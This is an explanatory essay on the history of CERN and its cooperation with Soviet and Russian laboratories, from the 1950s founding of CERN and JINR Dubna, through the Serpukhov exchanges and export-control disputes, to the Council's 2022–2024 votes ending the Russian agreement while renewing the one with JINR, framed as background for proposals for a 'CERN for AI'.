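# CERN's cooperation with Russia and rival powers, and what it suggests for AI

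## What are CERN and the Dubna institute, and why were there two?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory in Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Its physicists worked with Soviet institutes through much of the Cold War, and in 2024 it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia. People who write about AI policy now cite the Cold War work as evidence that rival powers can do advanced research together, and the end of the agreement as evidence that such arrangements break down.

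CERN's first Soviet partner was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow. Eleven socialist states founded it in 1956 to do much the same kind of physics as CERN. There were two such laboratories mostly for political reasons, but the explanation starts with their particle accelerators.

### Machines too costly for one country

An accelerator uses electric fields to push charged particles, often protons, close to the speed of light, and magnets to keep them on course. Physicists steer the beam into a target or a second beam and study what comes out. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, and because E = mc², making heavier particles requires more energetic collisions. Physicists usually measure this energy in gigaelectronvolts (GeV). A proton at rest has a little under 1 GeV.

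The laboratory with the highest beam energy could therefore do experiments that nobody else could. Staying there was expensive, partly because the energy available for making new particles rises more slowly than the beam energy. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, much of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy available in the collision is √(2m² + 2mE), where m is the proton's rest energy and E is the total energy of the incoming proton, and 2m of that is the rest energy of the two protons. A 10 GeV beam leaves a bit under 3 GeV for making new particles, and a 28 GeV beam leaves between 5 and 6, so nearly tripling the beam energy only about doubles the energy for new particles. Dubna's 10 GeV machine already needed a magnet weighing 36,000 tonnes, according to JINR's *History*.

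Lew Kowarski, a physicist who helped set up CERN, dated Europe's side of the problem to 1947, when a new type of accelerator in California began to produce discoveries. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), he recalled that by about 1950 no single European nation showed any willingness to pay for research at the forefront of the field. The planners' first seven-year budget for a joint laboratory was 120 million Swiss francs (about $27 million), which they soon raised to 130 million.

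### Rabi's proposal and what Washington wanted

Physicists wanted equipment, and politicians in the movement for European unity wanted joint projects to show for their efforts. The two groups met publicly at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Raoul Dautry, administrator of the French atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie calling for an international research institution with more money than any national laboratory had.

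Choosing a subject for joint research was difficult. Atomic energy made governments willing to spend, as Kowarski explained, but it also made them secretive and inclined to work alone. High-energy physics was related closely enough to uranium fission that a success could help the national atomic programmes, but different enough that governments could collaborate without revealing those programmes' secrets.

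At a UNESCO conference in Florence in June 1950, Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate from Columbia University, proposed that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, help countries set up regional research centres. The delegates adopted the resolution. Leading European physicists later called Rabi the father of CERN, although the United States never joined.

In Physics Today (2004), the historian John Krige explained why Rabi gets the credit. Rabi had the State Department's authorisation, so Europeans took his speech as a sign that Washington would not obstruct a nuclear laboratory on their continent. Krige also asked what the United States stood to gain. The first Soviet atomic bomb test, in August 1949, had already made secrecy towards allies look less useful.

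Germany was a large part of the reason for American interest. Rabi named West Germany as a possible member while the Allies still restricted German physics. A joint laboratory would revive German science while keeping it inside a non-military structure. The same thinking lay behind the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Western Europe. It also suited Washington to have good basic research done in Europe, because President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work.

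The last motive Krige gives is intelligence. In May 1950, a State Department panel chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner, with Rabi as a member, reported that scientific exchange let Americans discreetly judge what foreign colleagues could do, including Soviet ones. Krige suggests CERN could be a good place for Washington to do this, but gives no example of it happening.

American policy also shaped what the laboratory would contain. Rabi's model was Brookhaven, a Long Island laboratory that nine universities supported jointly. It had both an accelerator and a reactor, and many Europeans at first thought he was suggesting both. He emphatically opposed the reactor because he thought it would tie the laboratory to atomic power, and each government would then protect its own programme and private dealings with Washington instead of pooling resources. An accelerator could rebuild European physics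 without directly adding to anyone's military or industrial strength. The founders wrote this separation into Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), under which the organisation has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Robbert Dijkgraaf, a mathematical physicist and former Dutch science minister, goes further than Krige. In APS News' *The fight to keep science global* (2026), he calls CERN postwar diplomacy "disguised as a scientific project". He says the Europeans wanted American nuclear expertise, and Washington pointed them to particle physics. This seems too simple, because in Kowarski's account European physicists already saw high-energy physics as the obvious candidate by June 1950, and Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian who became CERN's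 first secretary-general, discussed it with Rabi on the eve of the speech. Kowarski was an insider writing for CERN and had some reason to stress European initiative. Still, the two sides could want the same machine for different reasons. Physics Today's review of Krige's book *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe* gives roughly this picture, in which European and American elites negotiate over American power in science and nobody simply imposes it.

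### The communist campaign and the missing word "Europe"

French communists had made a cruder version of Krige's argument half a century earlier. In 1953 the party's press attacked CERN as a product of the Berkner report and a scheme to put European talent at America's service, according to *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, 2025). Communist newspapers called Pierre Auger, the French physicist who had organised CERN's planning from inside UNESCO, an international agent. They accused him of promoting a multinational laboratory at the expense of national ones, above all the accelerator centre that Irène Joliot-Curie was leading at Orsay.

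Her husband Frédéric had run the French atomic energy programme until the government dismissed him in 1950, after he declared that progressive communist scientists would contribute nothing to a war against the Soviet Union. American diplomats had worried about him for years and were delighted by his dismissal.

A left-wing party in Geneva forced a referendum to keep the laboratory out, but over 70 per cent of voters backed CERN. The critics were partly right, since American officials did have a hand in the project, and Rabi had sat on the Berkner panel. Even in Krige's account, which emphasises American motives, European physicists and governments still built the laboratory.

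The founders also left some room for Eastern Europe to take part. UNESCO invited all its European members to the intergovernmental meeting in December 1951 to plan the laboratory, but the East European ones did not respond. The Soviet Union was not yet a UNESCO member. In the spring of 1953, a month after Stalin's death, its foreign minister announced that it was about to join, according to *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* (Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, 2024).

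The provisional agreement of 1952 had opened the planning body to "any European State". The negotiators dropped the word "European" from the 1953 convention, whose membership article refers to "other States". Hof and colleagues link the omission to CERN's location in neutral Switzerland. Under this wording, a Soviet bloc country could in principle apply, but admission required a unanimous vote of the existing members, so any one of them could block it. Socialist Yugoslavia, which was outside the bloc, was one of the twelve founders.

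### The Soviet side

After Stalin died, Soviet scientists pressed for more foreign contact. Nuclear physicists gained the most, even though they had the most secrets to keep, because the bomb project had given them powerful friends. In August 1955 a large Soviet delegation came to Geneva for a UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. According to a Soviet official's memoir cited by Hof and colleagues, the delegation informally proposed joining CERN while there, and CERN scientists rejected the idea.

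The stated reason was that CERN was admitting no new members for at least two years, so that it could concentrate on getting established. Its Council had discussed this in February, six months before the Soviet approach, so the policy was probably not meant to keep Moscow out. But physicists from France and Yugoslavia were meanwhile encouraging Poland to think about joining. The mixed messages looked to Moscow like an attempt to split the Eastern bloc.

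In November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister at the ministry in charge of Soviet atomic weapons and energy, sent a top-secret note to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. He argued that the United States had orchestrated the creation of CERN and would make extensive use of its results and scientists without being a member. He also worried that the Soviet Union might pay for materials and facilities and then lose access to them in the event of "possible complications", which implied some doubt about Swiss neutrality. Krige's evidence partly supports his claim about the United States. Russian institutes did eventually lose their agreement with CERN, in 2024.

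The ministry advised against joining CERN. It proposed an Eastern institute that would make its own agreement with CERN to exchange data and host each other's staff. Cooperation with CERN was therefore planned before Dubna existed as an international institute, but Moscow wanted a strong accelerator of its own first. When the Central Committee decided in January 1956 to invite twelve countries, it assured them that an Eastern institute did not mean isolation, since its accelerator would give them a secure basis for working with the capitalist West. Every invitation except the one to Yugoslavia, a CERN member, also included a warning about American influence over CERN.

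India and Yugoslavia sent no delegates. Delegates from the other countries met in Moscow in March and voted to keep "Eastern" out of the name, partly to make it easier for other states to join. They preferred "International", but the Central Committee chose "Joint", which suggests that it had the final say. Eleven countries signed the agreement on 26 March 1956: the Soviet Union, China, Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Albania, Mongolia and North Korea.

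The new institute was formally multinational, but the Soviet Union supplied the town and two accelerators, a 0.68 GeV machine and the 10 GeV one, which was still under construction. The larger machine started up in April 1957 and, by JINR's account, held the world energy record for almost three years, until CERN's proton synchrotron reached 28 GeV. CERN's planners had considered building around an existing national centre, with Copenhagen the favourite, but chose a new site partly to stress that the laboratory was truly multinational. Dubna, by contrast, was a converted secret laboratory, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, one of the first foreigners to work there, did so while it was still under military control. Dubna's staff also built a research reactor, which Rabi had ruled out for Europe. He feared that similarly influential governments would split over atomic power, which was presumably less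 of a problem at Dubna because one government owned nearly everything at the start.

CERN's refusal only partly explains why there were two laboratories. Vannikov's ministry had its own reasons for staying out and a record-breaking machine on the way. It is hard to imagine all twelve CERN members voting the Soviet Union in, or Moscow accepting one vote among thirteen.

Legally, JINR is an international organisation with member states, like CERN. The even larger accelerator that the Soviet Union opened near Serpukhov in 1967 belonged to IHEP, a national laboratory. CERN signed a separate agreement with IHEP that year.

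### How a country can take part in CERN

The CERN Council governs the laboratory. Each member state sends up to two delegates and has one vote, and most decisions require a simple majority. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members. Countries and institutes outside that group can take part in several ways.

| Form | What it provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Member state | A vote in the Council and full access to programmes, jobs and contracts, for a contribution in proportion to national income | The existing members, unanimously |
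| Associate member state | A seat without a vote, except at closed sessions, with lower contributions and fewer benefits | The Council |
| Observer | The right to attend open Council sessions, without a vote | The Council |
| International Cooperation Agreement | A legal framework for joint work, with separate protocols for each project and no seat | The Council |
| Memorandum of understanding | A share in the work and costs of a particular experiment | CERN, the participating institutes and their funding agencies |

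In June 2010, the CERN Council created associate membership and opened full membership to states anywhere in the world (CERN, 2010). An International Cooperation Agreement usually runs for five years and renews automatically unless one side gives notice. The convention requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states for co-operation with other organisations and institutions, including JINR. So although physicists propose and run the experiments, government delegates decide which outside partners CERN may have.

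CERN and JINR granted each other observer status in September 2014, and the CERN Council suspended JINR's in March 2022. The suspension only took away JINR's seat at meetings. Scientific work goes on under cooperation agreements, which are decided separately. The United States is an observer and also has a cooperation agreement, while China has only a cooperation agreement.

### Science diplomacy and "CERN for AI"

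Historians treat the founding of both CERN and the Dubna institute as science diplomacy, the use of scientific cooperation to serve foreign policy or to keep up contact between states. Hof and colleagues define it as a government's use of joint research or scientific advice to advance its interests abroad or to support international initiatives. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) defines it more loosely, as states conducting their relations through science or for its sake, and disputes the idea that Europeans invented the practice in the early Cold War. The objection is fair, since Silva Neto and Kojevnikov recount that in 1920 the Bolshevik government, which no foreign state yet recognised, sent a delegation under the physicist Abram Joffe to Europe to buy instruments and restore academic ties.

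"CERN for AI" is a much newer phrase that people use for various proposals for a publicly funded, multinational AI laboratory. They disagree about whether the members should be European states, Western allies or rivals as well, and about whether the staff should build the most advanced systems or concentrate on making them safe. They also draw on different parts of CERN's history. Konrad Seifert, for instance, argues for a European laboratory by retelling CERN's founding, with Amaldi as the hero and American defence interests in the background. His essay carries a half-joking label of near-propaganda and rests on about twenty hours of research. But the countries that founded CERN were broadly on one side of the Cold War, and they pooled their money with American approval. Cooperation between rivals came later, and it took place between separate laboratories, each with its own machines and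 its own supporting governments.

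## How did CERN work with Soviet laboratories during the Cold War?

The idea of exchanging staff came from JINR, the laboratory in Dubna. In late 1957 Marian Danysz, a Polish vice-director of JINR, visited Geneva and suggested to CERN's director-general, Cornelis Bakker, that the two laboratories exchange physicists and accelerator experts for short visits. William Owen Lock, the British physicist who later oversaw CERN's exchange programmes, gave this account in *Collaboration CERN-JINR (Dubna) and CERN-USSR 1955-1975* (1975). Little happened until February 1959, when Nikolai Bogolubov of JINR raised the subject again. Bakker consulted the member states, and according to CERN's archivists he told the Council that December that all the delegations favoured exchanges "provided they were reciprocal".

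Three JINR physicists arrived at CERN in July 1960 for six months, to work at the accelerators and on theory. Seven months later, three people from CERN went to Dubna. Hof and colleagues attribute the slow start to CERN's decision to finish its 28 GeV proton synchrotron first, much as Moscow had wanted a strong accelerator of its own before dealing with CERN. By 1962, visitors to Dubna were taking their families and needed some basic Russian. These arrangements were small and involved people far more than machinery, and the two directorates settled them by letter.

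### The Serpukhov agreement of 1967

IHEP's new accelerator near Serpukhov changed the scale of the work. On the night of 14 October 1967, it accelerated protons to 76 GeV, a world record. When a beam of that energy hits a stationary target, about 10 GeV is available for making new particles, nearly twice as much as at CERN. A CERN delegation led by Bernard Gregory, by then director-general, was visiting when the record was set. CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003) reports that the visitors had congratulated their hosts after a partial success on 12 October and warned that reaching full energy would take more work and time.

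The two sides already had a contract by then. Gregory's predecessor, Victor Weisskopf, had first discussed a collaboration with IHEP's director, Anatoly Logunov, during a trip on the Volga in the summer of 1964. IHEP's vice-director was particularly interested in a device for sorting particles that CERN had just started using. CERN's physicists wanted the energy available at Serpukhov. Bryan Montague, who led the project to build the sorting device, pointed out in November 1965 that Serpukhov could get them into the range of a planned American 200 GeV machine before the Americans switched it on.

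French President de Gaulle wanted closer ties with Moscow, and in 1966 France agreed to supply Serpukhov with Mirabelle, a huge bubble chamber, in exchange for access to the accelerator. (A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles that cameras photograph.) French delegates to the CERN Council then pressed for CERN to join in.

Gregory signed CERN's agreement on 4 July 1967 with Andronik Petrosyants, chairman of the Soviet State Committee for the Utilization of Atomic Energy, which controlled IHEP. CERN agreed to design, build, install and start up two systems. One was a fast ejection system, which takes the circulating protons out of the ring in a short burst and sends them to an external target. The other was a radiofrequency separator for the particles that come off the target. Magnets can sort these particles by momentum but not by type. Particles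 with the same momentum but different masses travel at slightly different speeds, so they reach the separator's oscillating field at slightly different times. The field pushes them in different directions depending on when they arrive, and an absorber stops the unwanted ones. Serpukhov's separator had to isolate kaons, short-lived particles with about half the mass of a proton, at momenta up to 36 GeV/c.

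In return, physicists from CERN and its member states could run experiments with electronic detectors at the accelerator and get bubble chamber film to analyse. They had to do both kinds of work in joint teams with Soviet scientists, under a committee of six scientists from each side. The agreement was to last five years from the first satisfactory operation of CERN's equipment. The complete beam line first ran in May and June 1972, long after the joint work had started, so the agreement allowed for well over five years of joint work.

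Soviet staff had to train in Geneva because drawings and manuals were not enough. Much of the knowledge needed to run such equipment is tacit, and people pick it up by working next to somebody who has it. CERN assembled and tested everything before shipping it, and Gregory argued in 1970 that Soviet physicists needed to be there to understand how to operate it. Trains and trucks then carried the equipment east in 1970 and 1971, and at one stage about 100 people from CERN, including wives and children, were in Protvino.

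According to Lock, about 50 Soviet scientists a year visited CERN between 1968 and 1975, while about 90 a year went from CERN and its member states to the Soviet Union. So whatever the Council had meant by reciprocity in 1959, it did not insist on equal numbers.

### Getting equipment past the export controls

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from communist countries. Members agreed on lists of embargoed items and applied to the committee for exceptions. The United States also claimed authority over American parts in other countries' products. The controls covered knowledge as well as goods, which was relevant to CERN because its plan included teaching Soviet engineers. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls, quotes a 1966 notice that warned manufacturers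 in bold print against revealing know-how about embargoed equipment to visitors and trainees from the communist bloc.

CERN's location in Switzerland helped, because Swiss officials interpreted their rules loosely and let the laboratory declare its own shipments. CERN and the Swiss sorted the equipment by origin. Switzerland alone could decide about anything made on its territory, including at CERN, while foreign components needed a re-export permit from the country that had made them. One list contained 22 commercial components from six countries, including France, Britain and the United States. The European governments approved theirs, but the United States blocked a laser and similar equipment, so the staff at Serpukhov had to find replacements.

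For a later shipment to Dubna, CERN argued that foreign parts made up only a small share of the value because most of it came from CERN's own development and assembly work. The Swiss representative concluded that a licence "for this one-off shipment" should be easy to get. The argument probably complied with the wording of the rules, but CoCom existed largely to stop the Soviet Union from learning how Western equipment worked, and a part's share of the price has little to do with how much could be learned from it.

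CERN and IHEP were discreet about the first transfers until they saw the publicity value. The shipments then became a regular feature in CERN's magazine.

### The British computers

A dispute over computers for Serpukhov reached the White House. International Computers Limited (ICL), which the British government had helped create by merging most of the country's computer makers, wanted to sell IHEP two 1906A machines. According to a press cutting in a CIA file, *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971), the licences were already pending in February 1970. That year the United States vetoed the sale because the machines had American components.

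Washington had more reason to worry about computers than about particle separators, which are of little use outside an accelerator laboratory. Aldrich explains in *GCHQ and UK Computer Policy* that governments regarded the largest computers as strategic weapons because these machines could break codes and help design nuclear bombs. In 1968 the United States had already stopped a much larger ICL deal with Moscow by threatening to cut off Britain's supply of components.

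*Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War*, by Grigoris Panoutsopoulos, describes serious friction between Washington and London over the Serpukhov computers, involving both the CIA and CoCom. Part of the CIA's role is documented in Edward Allen's memo of September 1970, *Material for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy Staff* (1970). The Office of Legislative Counsel had requested the material to address subjects raised by the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy. Allen enclosed an article on Serpukhov that he thought helped explain why Moscow needed large embargoed computers. He also enclosed a statement of the conditions that would protect American security if the sale went ahead, so the agency was at least considering terms for a sale. Allen called Serpukhov a "reactor center", which suggests he may not have known the place well.

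The British prime minister, Edward Heath, discussed the sale of the computers to Serpukhov with President Nixon in December 1970. He later appealed to Nixon personally, arguing that such trade mattered much more to Britain's smaller economy. Nixon took two months to reply but gave way. According to Hansard, Heath told Parliament in July 1971 that the United States had withdrawn its objection to the sale, which was worth over £5 million, and that the contract would include conditions to ensure peaceful use. *Swimming with the coelacanth* reports that, in exchange for American agreement, Britain was also to support "tight controls" on computers in the next review of CoCom's lists.

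### Why the Americans were slower

The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to exchange nuclear scientists in 1959, but the agreement produced little for a decade. The downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 hindered the exchange. Both governments also insisted on strict reciprocity, with equivalent specialists, resources and information going each way. CERN and IHEP had found it easier to exchange different kinds of contributions, such as a separator for time at an accelerator. Existing American laboratories had classified areas, which made it difficult to receive Soviet visitors.

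In 1966 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a joint experiment at Serpukhov, but by then the Soviets saw Europe as the more useful partner. Seaborg tried again in 1967 with a plan worded much like CERN's agreement, but the talks stalled. Physicists from the University of Illinois instead took part through CERN, in its second joint experiment with IHEP. A plane took the equipment for that experiment east in July 1969.

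In 1970, six American physicists spent six months at Serpukhov, the first long American stay under a direct arrangement. In Physics Today's *Cold War particle physics collaborations*, a junior member of the group remembered the Soviets as keen to draw attention to their accelerator and the science city around it. On 30 November that year, the American and Soviet governments signed a five-year agreement covering Serpukhov and the new National Accelerator Laboratory near Chicago, later called Fermilab. Each side supplied equipment and sent seven scientists to the other's laboratory.

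Hof and colleagues attribute much of this American effort to jealousy of CERN. American officials feared losing their lead in physics, and American physicists could point to the Europeans when they asked for money. The best evidence is that in 1970 Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, proposed to the Soviets a joint study of future accelerators without the Europeans. He did so partly because he resented the yearly seminars that European and Soviet laboratory directors had held since 1967. His Soviet counterpart, Mstislav Keldysh, refused, since Moscow gained more by working with both. Hof and colleagues date the first American invitation to those seminars to 1971, but Lock, who was at CERN at the time, wrote that scientists from the United States attended the one in Tbilisi in September 1969. If Lock was right, Handler had less reason to resent the seminars, because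 Americans had already taken part in one.

The seminars kept alive the idea of a "world accelerator" that the great powers would build and run together. Robert Wilson, later the first director of the laboratory near Chicago, had promoted it since 1960. After visiting the United States, one CERN physicist judged that "the main breakthrough required is political". In September 1971, 45 participants from the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe met at Morges, near Lausanne, and agreed to form a study group that would this time include the Europeans. In 1974, Wilson proposed merging CERN, IHEP and his own laboratory into a World Physics Institute under one "super-council".

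The shared accelerator Wilson proposed was never built. Hof and colleagues follow the historians Adrienne Kolb and Lillian Hoddeson, who argue that physicists wanted higher energies while governments wanted geopolitical gains. Under existing agreements, governments could send people to each other's machines while keeping ownership of their own and the prestige that came with it. Wilson was asking them to go much further and share control. The United States eventually turned the idea into a national project, the Superconducting Super Collider, but never finished it.

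### CERN gets the better machine

IHEP's advantage did not last. In March 1972 the accelerator near Chicago reached 200 GeV, and CERN was preparing its own larger machine, the Super Proton Synchrotron, which it first planned for 300 GeV and then for 400. CERN's physicists became less interested in working at Serpukhov, and Soviet physicists wanted to come to Geneva.

This let CERN ask the Soviets for more than it had in 1967, when it made financial concessions to get the agreement. At a meeting of government delegates in May 1974, the Italian representative said the Soviets should share the costs, and the director-general, Willibald Jentschke, wanted their teams to bring equipment. The Soviets were receptive, and CERN's head of administration reported after visiting Moscow that "adequate budgets seemed to be available".

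On 10 July 1975 the two sides signed a protocol to the 1967 agreement. It opened CERN's new accelerator and other installations to joint experiments, and provided for experiments at Soviet institutes. For the time being, CERN let Soviet teams take part in only one joint electronics experiment there at a time, apart from some overlap while teams were setting up. Visits by individual scientists and the supply of bubble chamber film continued as before.

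JINR did not need a new agreement. Four of its scientists had already come to CERN as individuals, and some of them helped propose an experiment at the new accelerator. Committees at both laboratories approved the experiment. Lock presumed that JINR needed no new agreement because it and CERN both counted as international organisations, while IHEP answered to a Soviet state committee.

### Czechoslovakia and Orlov

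On the night of 20 August 1968, Soviet and other Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, a founding member of JINR. Equipment for the first joint experiment at Serpukhov had left CERN in July. The yearly seminar of European and Soviet physicists still met in Austria in September. The experiment also went ahead. It took about a year, and in July 1969 most of the apparatus returned to Geneva by air.

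The invasion of Czechoslovakia raised doubts in principle about continuing exchanges with the Soviets. But by April 1969 Léon van Hove, CERN's leading theorist, was telling American colleagues that the Europeans were satisfied with the work at Serpukhov. CERN also had practical reasons to carry on, because its detectors were in Protvino and the separator was still under construction in Geneva. The American talks are harder to interpret, because they had stalled before the invasion for reasons that Hof and colleagues could not find in the archives. CERN's member governments reacted very differently after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

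A decade after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, CERN staff questioned whether exchanges with Soviet laboratories should continue, because the authorities there had imprisoned Yuri Orlov, a physicist and human rights activist. The exchanges continued, and from 1983 they included five more Soviet institutes, among them Moscow State University.

### Physics results and political effects

The best-known result from Serpukhov concerns cross-sections, which measure how readily particles interact. The team from CERN and IHEP found that as energy rose, cross-sections for most of the particles they tested on protons stayed constant, but the one for positively charged kaons increased by a few per cent between 15 and 55 GeV/c. Experiments at CERN and Fermilab later confirmed this "Serpukhov effect" at higher energies and found the same rise for all hadrons, the family of particles that includes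 protons and kaons. A CERN Courier article marking IHEP's fortieth anniversary also credits the institute with discovering scale invariance in hadron collisions, a regularity in how particle production changes with energy. The article is probably somewhat generous given the occasion, but the later measurements support the main result on cross-sections.

CERN's own accelerator could not have reached most of that energy range. IHEP might have found the effect without CERN, though it is hard to say how much later. CERN's share of the work at Serpukhov was modest. Lock listed five joint experiments under the agreement by 1975, one of which was still being installed. Volodko and Sychkov report in *JINR - IHEP cooperation* (2023) that, over a longer period, JINR's physicists carried out more than 50 experiments there and used about a third of the accelerator's experimental time. In one of these,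 JINR and American physicists made the first direct measurement of the size of the pion, another short-lived particle.

Evidence that any of this eased political tension is much weaker, though many of those involved hoped it would. Gilberto Bernardini, an Italian adviser to CERN, called the Serpukhov venture "of a political rather than scientific nature", and expected trouble persuading his government to spend a large sum if the physics was doubtful. Petrosyants, at the opening ceremony for CERN's equipment in June 1972, linked it to Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union. Lock wrote about personal friendships, which some participants valued as highly as the science. He had helped run the programme, but there is no reason to doubt the friendships. However, they do not show that government policy changed, and Hof and colleagues do not trace any Soviet or Western concession to the exchanges.

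There is better evidence that politics shaped the exchanges. France went to Serpukhov as part of de Gaulle's opening to Moscow. In 1974, during the talks on European security and cooperation that led to the Helsinki summit, CERN's managers delayed decisions on renewing their exchange agreements. They acknowledged in an internal report that the outcome of the talks would affect how much scientific contact with the East member states would permit.

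## Why did CERN end its cooperation with Russia and Belarus but keep its agreement with Dubna?

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of those scientists belonged to JINR. Russian institutes had also helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator since 2008, and the detectors around it. One of those detectors, CMS, contains brass from more than a million shell casings that the Soviet Navy had stockpiled in the Second World War. The brass arrived in 2002 and 2003 as machined parts for the detector's calorimeter, which measures particles' energy.

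Despite these numbers, Russia had a weak legal position at CERN. It applied for associate membership in 2012, withdrew the application in 2018 to seek full membership, and in 2019 settled for another five-year cooperation agreement. In an interview for T-invariant's *Kovalchuk proposes that our scientists become a dish on the table*, Andrei Seryakov, a physicist from St Petersburg who worked at CERN for a decade, said Russia didn't become a member because of money. Members pay cash and get much of it back as orders for their industries, but firms in the larger European economies already had those orders, so Russia benefited more from supplying its own equipment than it would have from paying cash. Russia therefore entered 2022 as an observer without a vote, and its cooperation agreement was due to expire.

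### From suspension to termination

At an extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, two weeks into the invasion, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. The resolution, printed in CERN's *Two hundred and sixth session of the Council* (2022), cites a UN General Assembly vote in which all 23 CERN member states had deplored the invasion. But the measures were the Council's own, since the General Assembly had imposed no sanctions and Russia can veto any in the Security Council.

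On 25 March the Council went further, condemning Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion, stopping joint events and no longer admitting new people from institutes in Russia and Belarus. It also endorsed the management's decision to suspend exchanges of money, materials and staff. A separate resolution that day put similar restrictions on JINR in Dubna. The agreement with JINR stayed in force, and its scientists already at CERN kept working on their experiments, so T-invariant is wrong to describe this as a complete end to cooperation.

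In June 2022 the Council was already treating Dubna more gently than Russia. Both agreements would renew automatically unless CERN gave at least six months' notice. In CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council declared that it intended to terminate the Russian agreement when it expired. That declaration required the votes of two-thirds of all member states. CERN's resolution of the same title on JINR (2022) promised only a review before the notice deadline, and a simple majority of the members voting could pass it.

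By waiting for the agreements to expire, CERN gave the experiments more than two years to hand over Russian responsibilities and left time for the war to end. Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's director-general, said the decision left "the door ajar", Research Professional News reported. Seryakov remembers feeling relieved, because he and many colleagues thought everything would be over in two years.

On 15 December 2023, the CERN Council voted to terminate its cooperation with Russia and Belarus. CERN's *Two-hundred-and-fourteenth session of the Council* (2023) gives the end dates as 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia. With the usual six months' notice required, the Council had less than two weeks left to decide about Belarus.

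CERN does not publish how its members vote. T-invariant, citing The Geneva Observer, reports that at least Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained from the vote on ending cooperation with Russia. If the decision needed two-thirds of all members, as in June 2022, it required 16 of 23 votes, and abstaining had the same effect as voting against. Six abstentions would leave 17 votes, so if the report is right, the decision passed with at most one vote to spare.

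### Thirteen votes out of 23

The JINR agreement was due to expire on 27 January 2025, so the Council had until late July 2024 to give notice. According to T-invariant, a first vote to end the agreement failed in March, and Germany's abstention was decisive. On 20 June, 13 of the 23 members voted to end it, three short of the 16 needed. CERN's *Two-hundred-and-seventeenth session of the Council* (2024) records only that the Council "decided not to terminate" the agreement.

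T-invariant is the only source for the figure of 13, but Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* confirms that the vote fell short of two-thirds. Many countries abstained, and only Hungary clearly opposed the exclusion. The two-thirds threshold also fits the convention and the 2022 resolution on Russia. The simple majority that sufficed for JINR in 2022 is consistent with this, because the Council was then only promising a review.

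Most members therefore wanted to end the agreement, but it renewed automatically. It would have lapsed if the rules had required a two-thirds vote to renew it. If both reported counts are correct, a net shift of three or four governments separated the vote that excluded Russia from the one that left the Dubna agreement in place.

CERN publicly cited JINR's legal status as the reason. Its spokesperson Arnaud Marsollier told Swissinfo that the institute is internationally organised, much like CERN. Hungary's delegate, László Lengyel, said the vote was about continuing a research collaboration that worked well, and denied that it was political. But the Council knew that JINR was not very independent. In a 2022 resolution, it acknowledged JINR's close ties to the Russian government, which provides most of the institute's funding.

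Vladimir Putin drew attention to those ties by visiting Dubna on 13 June 2024, a week before the vote. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, also came. Putin said afterwards that joint work by science and industry was crucial for the country's security. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to CERN, had represented his government at JINR for most of the years from 1997 to 2022, and he campaigned against renewal. But Ukraine, as an associate member, had no vote.

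JINR kept a restricted form of its old agreement with CERN. *Report from CERN* (Mnich, 2024), by CERN's director for research and computing, sets out the terms.

| | Institutes in Russia | JINR |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Ended on 30 November 2024 | Renewed until January 2030 |
| Scientists already at CERN | Had to find an employer outside Russia or leave | May stay in their current experiments |
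| New scientists | None since March 2022 | None since March 2022 |
| New joint projects | None since March 2022 | None since March 2022 |
| Observer status | Suspended | Suspended |

Some physicists had hoped that colleagues from Russian institutes could keep working with CERN by transferring to JINR. CERN's ban on newcomers prevented this, and so did Mikhail Kovalchuk, an ally of Putin who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre. Several scientists told T-invariant that he had forbidden staff at Kurchatov and its affiliated institutes, including those in Protvino, to take up a JINR affiliation. Kovalchuk said that most Russian specialists at CERN were his employees and that getting them back was "a gift". The Russian government, however, objected to the break, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised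 by Moscow*.

### What the break cost

CERN and its partners had to cover the 2.3 million Swiss francs ($2.7 million) a year that Russia was due to pay towards running the experiments. They also had to find another 50 million francs, over several years, to replace equipment that Russia had promised for upgrades to the accelerator and detectors. Joachim Mnich told Physics Today that in most cases the laboratory had passed on what the departing Russians knew, but "there may be exceptions where science will suffer".

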